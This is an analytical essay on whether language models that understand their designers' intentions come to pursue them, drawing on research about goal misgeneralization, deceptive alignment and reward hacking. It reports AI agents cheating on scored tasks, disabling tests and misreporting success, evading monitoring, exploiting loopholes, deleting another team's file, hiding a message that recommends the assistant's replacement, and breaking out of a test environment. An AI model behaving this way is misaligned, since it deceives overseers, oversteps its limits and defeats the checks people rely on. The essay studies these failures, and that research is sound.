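Readers still disagree about what Bensinger was claiming. Many take the essay to mean that an AI could understand its instructions and disregard them. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that Bensinger described almost the opposite danger, an AI that follows its given goal too exactly and disregards only what people meant by it. The passages Barnett quotes support this reading. In them, Bensinger also assumes that programmers write the goal themselves,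 which nobody does for a language model. The essay's point that an AI's later understanding doesn't automatically replace its earlier goal still applies to language models.

Barnett distinguishes three things that this debate often conflates: whether an AI understands human values, whether it lets people specify them by answering reliably when asked if an outcome is good or bad, and whether it cares about them. Understanding isn't enough to let people specify values, because an AI that understands them could lie or say nothing. In the Oslo flight example, an assistant might know that Alice would hate a 19-hour layover, tell her so if she asked, and still book it.

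Barnett argued that GPT-4 had come close to solving the second problem, specification. It could judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person and usually did what people meant. He didn't claim that it cared. But he thought people at MIRI had also expected specification to be hard, and that GPT-4's success should make them more hopeful. As one example of that expectation, he cited a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

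Part of the disagreement is about when AI would come to understand language and human values. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If AI understands language only when it is almost that powerful, this understanding is little help in making it safe. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect models to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. A later review of Barnett's essay says that in 2007 people thought only a superintelligence could extract human values in a convenient form, and that it would kill everyone before they could use the result.

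Barnett's critics reply that he is answering a claim they never made. Soares's impression is that people used to argue that an AI could of course learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and watching people, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". Yudkowsky has since said that his story was about how complex human values are and wasn't a parable about AI. A year later Barnett admitted that he had worded the essay carelessly, and restated his main point without the history. Older thought experiments imagined an AI that would carry out a flawed goal literally and to the extreme, whereas language models usually follow instructions as the user meant them.

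Barnett's argument supports the first premise of the hopeful argument and, to some extent, the fourth. A model that can reliably say which outcomes are bad can label far more discriminating examples than human raters could. However, the reliability of those labels depends on the model's honesty, and a model that has learned to say what people would believe will repeat their mistakes. The critics are right that neither point establishes the third premise, because both the intended goal and a goal of winning approval would produce good behaviour on ordinary requests.

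Anthropic treats understanding and behaviour as separate tasks in training. *Constitutional AI Alignment* presents the method as a modern answer to the problem in Yudkowsky's story. According to the paper, Claude writes material that helps future versions understand the company's constitution. To train behaviour directly, Claude also writes responses that follow the constitution and ranks possible responses.

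### Helpfulness without a helpful motive

Yudkowsky and Soares made the pessimistic case again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* (2026) quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. In the book's online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* says that an AI could act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons that would not lead to a happy ending.

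Another part of the supplement, *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, explains how a system can do useful work without the human motive for it. Somebody who notices an odd patch of dirt may investigate out of curiosity. A machine could instead estimate how useful the information would be and investigate only when it was worth the effort. Likewise, a helpful assistant might find out what Alice wants because that is useful for its task, without caring about her.

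Yudkowsky and Soares also think that caring in the right way is a small target. If a superintelligence had every human value except a liking for novelty, it might repeat the same best day forever. They don't expect that outcome, because anyone able to get so close would almost surely be able to avoid it. The example is a strong argument against handing the future to an AI whose values are nearly right. It is a weaker argument against a model whose goal is to do what its designers intend, because the designers would object to the repetition and the model would have a reason to listen. This is why Herd wants a system that checks with people.

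When the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares why helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope, he answered with an analogy to human evolution. MIRI's 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, makes a similar comparison. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they haven't given up contraceptives. Human evolution is therefore at least one clear case in which a powerful optimising process produced minds that came to understand what it had selected for without adopting it as their goal.

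The analogy, however, leaves out the order of events. Hubinger and colleagues point out that early humans couldn't have learned about DNA from what they could see. They had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to turn into a goal, so they evolved desires for food, company and sex, and learned the concept long afterwards. A language model, by contrast, has read about designers and their intentions before fine-tuning begins. The human case therefore shows that understanding doesn't replace goals that are already in place, but not that training would ignore a concept available from the start.

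Another argument from Hubinger and colleagues does apply to a knowledgeable model. Working from the ultimate objective takes effort every time. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that stubbing a toe might slightly lower its chances of having children twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain simply avoids the table leg. Likewise, a model could work out what its designers would want in each conversation, or training could make polite, complete answers a goal in themselves. Goals of the second kind take less computation to follow and usually earn the same reward. This is an objection to the second premise, because pointing at a concept may be easy even when acting on it takes a lot of computation. Reasoning models can think longer about each answer, which probably weakens the objection without removing it.

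### From a possible gap to a likely one

Much of the reply shows only that a model can understand an intention without adopting it. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the conditions for deceptive alignment can be possible without being likely. Shah and colleagues say that their account of goal misgeneralization can't predict which goal training will produce. They expect inductive bias to make one goal much more likely than the other, but don't say which. This is enough to show that the hopeful argument falls short of proof, but defeating it would require an argument that training favours the rival goal.

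*How likely is deceptive alignment?* calls deceptive alignment the default outcome. Its stronger argument is that training reaches deception by smaller steps, but nobody has measured those steps in a language model.

Sceptics also question whether a model has a hidden planner inside it. In the January 2025 exchange published as *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, one participant agrees that fine-tuning a model to deceive people will produce a deceptive model, but disputes that ordinary training would produce an inner agent that pursues its own ends and pretends to be aligned. If no such agent exists, the part of the reply about deception does not apply. The scheduler is still a problem, because a model can have a fixed habit of booking restaurants without secretly planning anything.

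By 2026 much of the argument had moved to models people could use. *Monday AI Radar 22* covers both Harry Law's explanation of the idea that training on an immense body of human text predisposes models to understand human values and to pursue them, and Ryan Greenblatt's argument that current models already show everyday misalignment that could become catastrophic. Critics of the hopeful argument already accept that models can understand human values, but the idea Law explains goes further by claiming that training also predisposes models to pursue them.

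### Acting through what the model understands

A supporter of the hopeful argument can defend that word by pointing to how a language model works. Bensinger's genie had a goal that its programmers wrote and, separately, a growing knowledge of the world. A language model isn't designed with that division. To predict what a helpful librarian will say next, it has to infer what the visitor wants, and that inference directly affects which words it produces. Fine-tuning then adjusts the same network. In this picture, understanding already leads to action, and fine-tuning only has to make it do so more reliably.

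Some of the evidence on emergent misalignment fits this well. GPT-4o seems to use its toxic persona feature both to recognise villains in text and to behave like them. The reply's second premise, that knowledge and goals are separate facts, is therefore less clear-cut for GPT-4o than it looks for a genie.

But text also contains flatterers and confidence tricksters. To predict what a trickster will say, a model has to represent what the victim wants and use it against the victim, which links understanding to action just as closely as helping would. Shared representations therefore explain how a language model could easily come to act on its knowledge of people's intentions, but whether it serves those intentions depends on which character its training has strengthened.

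There is also direct evidence of a gap between understanding an intention and adopting it. Baines and colleagues found one with their charter, and the research organisation METR has reported models that could recognise the intended behaviour but did something else. These findings count against versions of the hopeful argument in which understanding is enough. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which understanding makes the intended goal easier to learn when the rewards favour it.

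### Knowledge that could expose a model

Shah and colleagues point out that a model has no reason to deceive its designers unless it knows that they wouldn't approve. If a model understands what people want and deceives them while doing something else, that knowledge must be somewhere in the model, and researchers might be able to find it. By contrast, the CoinRun agent didn't know that anyone wanted it to get the coin, so its activity contained no such knowledge for researchers to find.

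They suggest two ways to use this knowledge. Researchers could look for it in the model's internal computations and train against behaviour that the model itself represents as unwanted. Researchers could also have other models help with the evaluation, for example by rewarding two AI systems for exposing flaws in each other's answers. The evaluating model would often share parameters or internal activity with the model under test, in the hope that each can reveal what the other knows. Training with the first method may produce a model that deceives the detector as well.

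While the deceptive model is in training, its actions are the ones its designers want, so a search for signs that it knows it is misbehaving would find none. Researchers would have to detect its reason for behaving well, which is harder to label than a bad action. The scheduler has nothing to hide in training either, because at that stage Alice does want to go to restaurants. Its knowledge and its goal first conflict when she asks for a video call, and a monitor that could read both would have to catch the conflict before the scheduler started talking about curry.

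## Models that recognise the intended behaviour and do something else

Real models have acted against intentions they could describe. In June 2025, Von Arx, Chan and Barnes of METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, about agents working on automatically scored programming and AI research tasks. On some tasks, OpenAI's o3 got a high score in ways the people who set the task plainly hadn't wanted. When the researchers asked o3 10 times whether one such plan fitted the user's intention, the answer was no every time.

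Instructions not to cheat barely changed how often o3 cheated. It still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the work as real research. If o3 had cheated only because it didn't know what the user wanted, telling it should have reduced the cheating much more.

The rate of cheating depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks. Agents can usually see how RE-Bench scores their work, which makes a shortcut easier to find.

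These rates cover only the cheating that METR detected. On some tasks o3 thought it had complied, so those cases look more like misreadings of the user than knowing disregard. The ten answers concern a single plan, which the researchers asked o3 about. A model that can identify a breach when asked may not consider the matter while it works, just as the agents that Liu and colleagues studied often had evidence they never used.

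Some models consider the intended behaviour while they work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents misrepresented their success in about 2% of them and evaded monitoring in a similar share. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then disabled them without saying so.

### Impossible tasks and convenient readings

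When a task has an honest solution, it can be hard to tell whether a model earned its score. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering coding tasks so that their tests conflict and a model can pass only by cheating. The intended behaviour is to report that the task can't be done.

Models often cheat on these tasks despite explicit instructions not to. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of runs on one task and 41% on another. Google's Gemma-4-31B cheated in 42% of runs in a similar experiment. Qwen often gave an excuse, such as that the test contained a typo. The instructions had ruled out correcting typos, though a programmer might otherwise think that fixing an obvious one would help the user.

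Models can also exploit ambiguity in an instruction. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin gave models a goal, then an ambiguous user request that conflicted with it. Suppose a model's goal is to keep as many biscuits as possible, and a user asks it to hand over some. Handing over one arguably satisfies the request, but the user obviously wanted more. Stronger models found and used such loopholes, and explicitly identified both the ambiguity and the conflicting goals in their reasoning.

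To exploit a loophole, a model has to notice that the user probably meant something else. The experiment therefore supports the reply's claim that a model can use its knowledge of an intention to pursue a different goal. But the researchers supplied that goal in the prompt, so the result can't show that training would produce such a goal.

### How often current models cheat

By late 2026, cheating rates differed greatly between models. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward hacking test of 20 models. The test measures the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross.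 One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
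| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the rates for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least.

Gray Swan's definition is broad enough to include some carelessness, such as an agent deleting another team's file without checking whether anyone needed it. A model that recognises a test might also behave better than it would in ordinary use. The rates can't be compared with METR's figures for o3 because the tasks are different.

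The UK AI Security Institute also tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of them would not admit it when asked, unlike o3, which readily said that its plan went against the user's intention. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against what the user intended, 25 of which involved both exceeding the task's scope and some form of deception. The catalogue shows that such behaviour occurs outside a few laboratory tasks, but it can't give a rate because nobody counts the runs without incidents.

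### What differences in knowledge can explain

Some models may have cheated less than others in Gray Swan's tests because they understood their users better, but the published rates don't settle this because they don't include a separate measure of what each model thought the user wanted. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less than its Gemini 3.8 Flash, yet it is hard to believe that Gemini 3.8 Flash failed, in most of its runs, to see that the user would object.

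Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, come closer to measuring the effect of knowledge. They adapted small grid worlds in which the reward an agent sees can differ from a hidden score that reflects what the designers want. In one, the designers want a boat to complete laps, but it can keep collecting reward by moving back and forth over the same spot.

Most of the tests didn't tell the model its objective. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged −9 on the hidden score without being told the goal and 22 when told to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a version trained to reason, averaged 48 without being told the goal. Stating the goal closed a little over half the gap between the two. The rest may reflect weaker planning as much as a different aim, but much of what looked like reward hacking in the Instruct model came from not knowing what to do.

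Misunderstanding can also make a model look well behaved. In another grid world, the designers want the agent to let itself be interrupted. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it took the interruption symbol for something to collect and walked into it. A model's rate of cheating, low or high, therefore doesn't prove whether it understands its designers.

A more direct way to test for missing knowledge is to tell the model exactly what it must not do. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) does this in eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a model has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty, and an automatic check tests only whether every summary is present and correctly formatted. The model can say that the file is empty or make up a summary. In another, a sales agent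 can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales.

All the leading models they tested violated the intent of the task at least some of the time in most settings. The researchers then added an instruction to each setting that named the exploit and told the model not to use it. This lowered the average cheating rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Cheating almost disappeared in the sales setting, but the instruction made much less difference in two coding settings where one test expected a wrong answer.

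These results are more encouraging than METR's, possibly because a general instruction not to cheat leaves the model to decide what counts as cheating. Naming the exploit removes that uncertainty, so any cheating that continues is hard to blame on ignorance, although a few cases could come from forgetting the instruction or failing to apply it. The improvement is harder to interpret, because a sales agent that stops recording invalid sales may have learned that the company objects to them, or may have known all along and given the company's wishes more weight once somebody spelled them out.

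Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that developers usually can't name every exploit in advance, so warnings will probably work less well in practice. If a model had adopted "do what the designers intend" as its goal, a list of forbidden shortcuts would add little. Such lists often help, which suggests that many models need more than their own understanding of the user to behave as intended.

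### What training adds

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models with public weights. In each pair, developers had made the second model by further training the first. This training included reinforcement learning for reasoning on maths and coding problems that a program can check. Both models had the same pretraining, so they started with the same knowledge of people.

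In every pair, the second model cheated at a higher rate than the first. The increases ranged from 32%, for the Olmo 3 pair, to 170%. The first Olmo 3 model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models trained with reinforcement learning. The smallest increase among the other pairs was 56%.

This counts against an explanation based on knowledge alone, because practising maths and coding is unlikely to have made the models forget what users want. However, the training also made them more capable, and some of the earlier models couldn't make enough progress on the harder tasks to cheat. Part of the increase could therefore come from models becoming able to act on a tendency they already had.

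Cheating rose much more in coding settings than elsewhere, by an average of 301% compared with 43%. The researchers suggest this may be because much of the training involved coding. But the smaller increase elsewhere matters for the question of goals, because some of those settings look nothing like a programming problem. In one, a customer service agent has to share a link where customers can rate it, and the researchers measure whether it withholds the link more often from angry customers. In another, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends a replacement for the assistant.

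Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably reduce cheating. All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort cheated somewhat more at high effort, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models cheated most, or tied for most, with no reasoning at all. Extra reasoning may sometimes help a model find the exploit. Cheating doesn't seem to be mainly a hasty response, since more thought should then have reduced it.

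### A drive for the score or a history of flawed rewards

One reading of these results is that reinforcement learning gives models a drive to score well, either for the score itself or for the approval of whoever judges the work. Such a drive would explain why cheating spread to tasks unlike those in training. It also fits the growing influence of the grader's preferences on o3, and the finding in *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* that a model came to prefer hints about reward over direct instructions.

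If this reading is right, training selected a goal the model already represented, as the hopeful argument's third premise predicts, but the wrong one.

The behaviour may also come from mistakes in the training environments. If a grading program rewards a solution that only appears to work, training makes that kind of solution more likely. Claude Sonnet 3.7 has a habit of writing code that handles only the test cases, and according to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic has attributed this partly to rewards for similar behaviour during training. This isn't strictly goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues define it, because the feedback was wrong.

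Even a good detector can leave such a mistake in place. Suppose a task is impossible, a successful cheat earns 1 point, and a check catches four out of five cheats and gives those no points. Cheating then earns 0.2 points on average. If an honest report of failure also earns nothing, training will favour cheating, even if the model understands that its designers would prefer the report. For training to favour the report, it would have to earn more than 0.2 points, or a caught cheat would have to lose points.

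Çağatan and Zhao observed this kind of training in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The reward the models could see went up, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell. The models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that brought some reward, and they settled on it before trying a safer one. Larger models and prompts that encouraged exploration didn't solve the problem. On this account, a model can behave this way without caring about reward, simply by repeating what worked.

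The two readings overlap, since flawed rewards could teach a model either a set of habits or a general drive for the score. Habits should appear mainly in tasks similar to the training tasks, whereas a general drive should appear wherever there is a score to gain. The four pairs of models seem to show a mixture, with a large increase in coding and a smaller one elsewhere. Anthropic's experiments with its own training tasks showed that cheating in training can also affect a model's wider character, so the increase outside coding may not come from a drive for the score.

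Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations because developers of leading models don't publish their training environments. They also suggest that the style of reasoning such training encourages may lead to cheating even when no cheat earned a reward. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with the usual automatic checks and one with checks that never reward a cheat. If cheating on new tasks rose in both copies, flawed rewards couldn't be the whole explanation.

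If only the first copy cheated more in such a test, supporters of the hopeful argument could reply that they had assumed rewards that favour the intended goal, and that the remedy is to fix the rewards. If the second copy also cheated more, knowledge and correct feedback together would have failed to produce the intended goal. The low cheating rates for OpenAI's newest models suggest that developers can reduce cheating, but they don't show whether those models have adopted users' intentions as a goal or learned that evaluators are good at catching cheats.

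### Tasks that look like games

A model might also think that cheating is allowed. People who enter programming contests or hacking competitions often admire a clever exploit, and a model has read a lot of what they write. If it mistakes a test for such a contest, it may assume that the user wants the highest score by any means. It would then have the intended goal but misunderstand what the goal requires. Wheaton's version of the hopeful argument allows for this.

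*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* (2025), which adapts a chess game, a research task and a shutdown test, found that behaviour resembling reward hacking was highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also gave Gemma a business task in which it could open a competitor's finished work. The instructions didn't make clear whether this was allowed, and Gemma's reasoning gave no clear sign that it saw anything wrong with doing so, so it would be a mistake to count this as knowing disregard of the designers' intent.

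*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the effect of context on a much larger scale, with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. Of the agents told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

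An accepted cheat is evidence about the rules, so part of this increase may come from agents reasonably inferring what the people in charge want. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. A rejection is evidence that the behaviour is unwelcome, so an agent that was only trying to work out what was permitted should have avoided it.

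The effect also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Both sides of each comparison used the same models, so differences in what the models learned before deployment can't explain these gaps. Imitation may explain much of the change, since a language model tends to continue the pattern in its context, as Gopher did when it kept asking questions.

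The games explanation fits o3 least well. It told METR that its plan went against the user's intention, and it kept cheating when the prompt described real research. A model might not believe such a prompt. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that their models extremely rarely wrote about being tested, but the researchers had little access to the full reasoning of most of the models, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down. The real coding sessions are harder to explain as games, because users had actual work for the agents to do.

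### Pressure after repeated failure

People who cheat in exams may start out honestly and give in when things go badly, so they don't necessarily have cheating as a goal. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues looked for something similar inside three language models.

The researchers had each model write stories about people doing everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or repairing a leak, with the work going well in some and badly in others. None of the stories involved cheating, and the instructions ruled out emotional words. The researchers took the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of story as a direction, which they call task badness. As a check, they told the models how many times a program had failed its tests and how many seconds the tests had taken. Activity along this direction rose with the number of failures but not with the number of seconds.

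In Qwen3.6-27B, the measure also rose over the ten turns before the model cheated on an impossible task, from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the model's activity. It hardly changed in runs without cheating. After the cheat, it dropped to 0.8%, close to its level on tasks the model could solve. In runs where the model kept failing honestly, it ended at 5.6%.

Qwen did not cheat at a fixed level of task badness. In 73% of the runs without cheating, task badness at some point reached the level at which Qwen cheated in other runs. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues therefore describe task badness as a pressure that makes cheating more likely, and they tested this by changing it directly. Subtracting a moderate amount of the task badness direction cut Qwen's cheating on one task from 97% to 39%, while subtracting a desperation direction in the same way cut it only to 64%. On another task,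 adding the task badness direction raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

Across these moderate changes, Qwen always recognised that no honest solution could pass the tests, yet its cheating rate moved by tens of percentage points. This is strong evidence that something other than missing knowledge affects whether it cheats. Even when Qwen didn't cheat, it didn't give the benchmark's intended response, which was to report that the task was impossible. Instead, it kept submitting honest attempts until it ran out of submissions.

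A larger change stopped the cheating completely, but for the wrong reason. In 13 of 20 runs, Qwen repeatedly reported that the test had passed just after receiving a message that it had failed, a problem that measuring only cheating would have missed.

The evidence from the other two models was weaker. Subtracting task badness cut cheating from 42% to 20% in Gemma and from 18.7% to 4.0% in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. But in GPT-OSS the measure was just as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, so it indicated failure but didn't predict whether the model would cheat. On the business task with unclear rules, changing the measure had no effect on Gemma. The changes that worked in Qwen were about ten times as large as the natural rise before a cheat, so pressure of this kind probably explains only part of ordinary cheating.

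Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that pressure may have contributed to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on a very hard cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The experiments used different models and didn't examine the internal activity of those agents.

Cheating under pressure doesn't require a lasting rival goal, so it gives little support to the idea of a model that pretends to share its designers' aims. But it also counts against the hopeful argument that training will make the intended goal govern what the model does, because a goal that the model stops following after a run of failures doesn't govern its behaviour very firmly. Training might also strengthen the pattern. If cheating ends a long series of failures and earns a reward, reinforcement learning will make the model more likely to respond to failure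 by cheating.

Giving models an acceptable way to stop can help. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models that they could skip a task they couldn't solve or withdraw from it. In the setting with the missing article, this cut the rate of invented answers to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it was 7%. The option helped less in the coding settings, and only the models from OpenAI and xAI improved clearly on average across the three settings where they tried it. Developers could also reward models during training for honestly reporting failure, which neither study tested.
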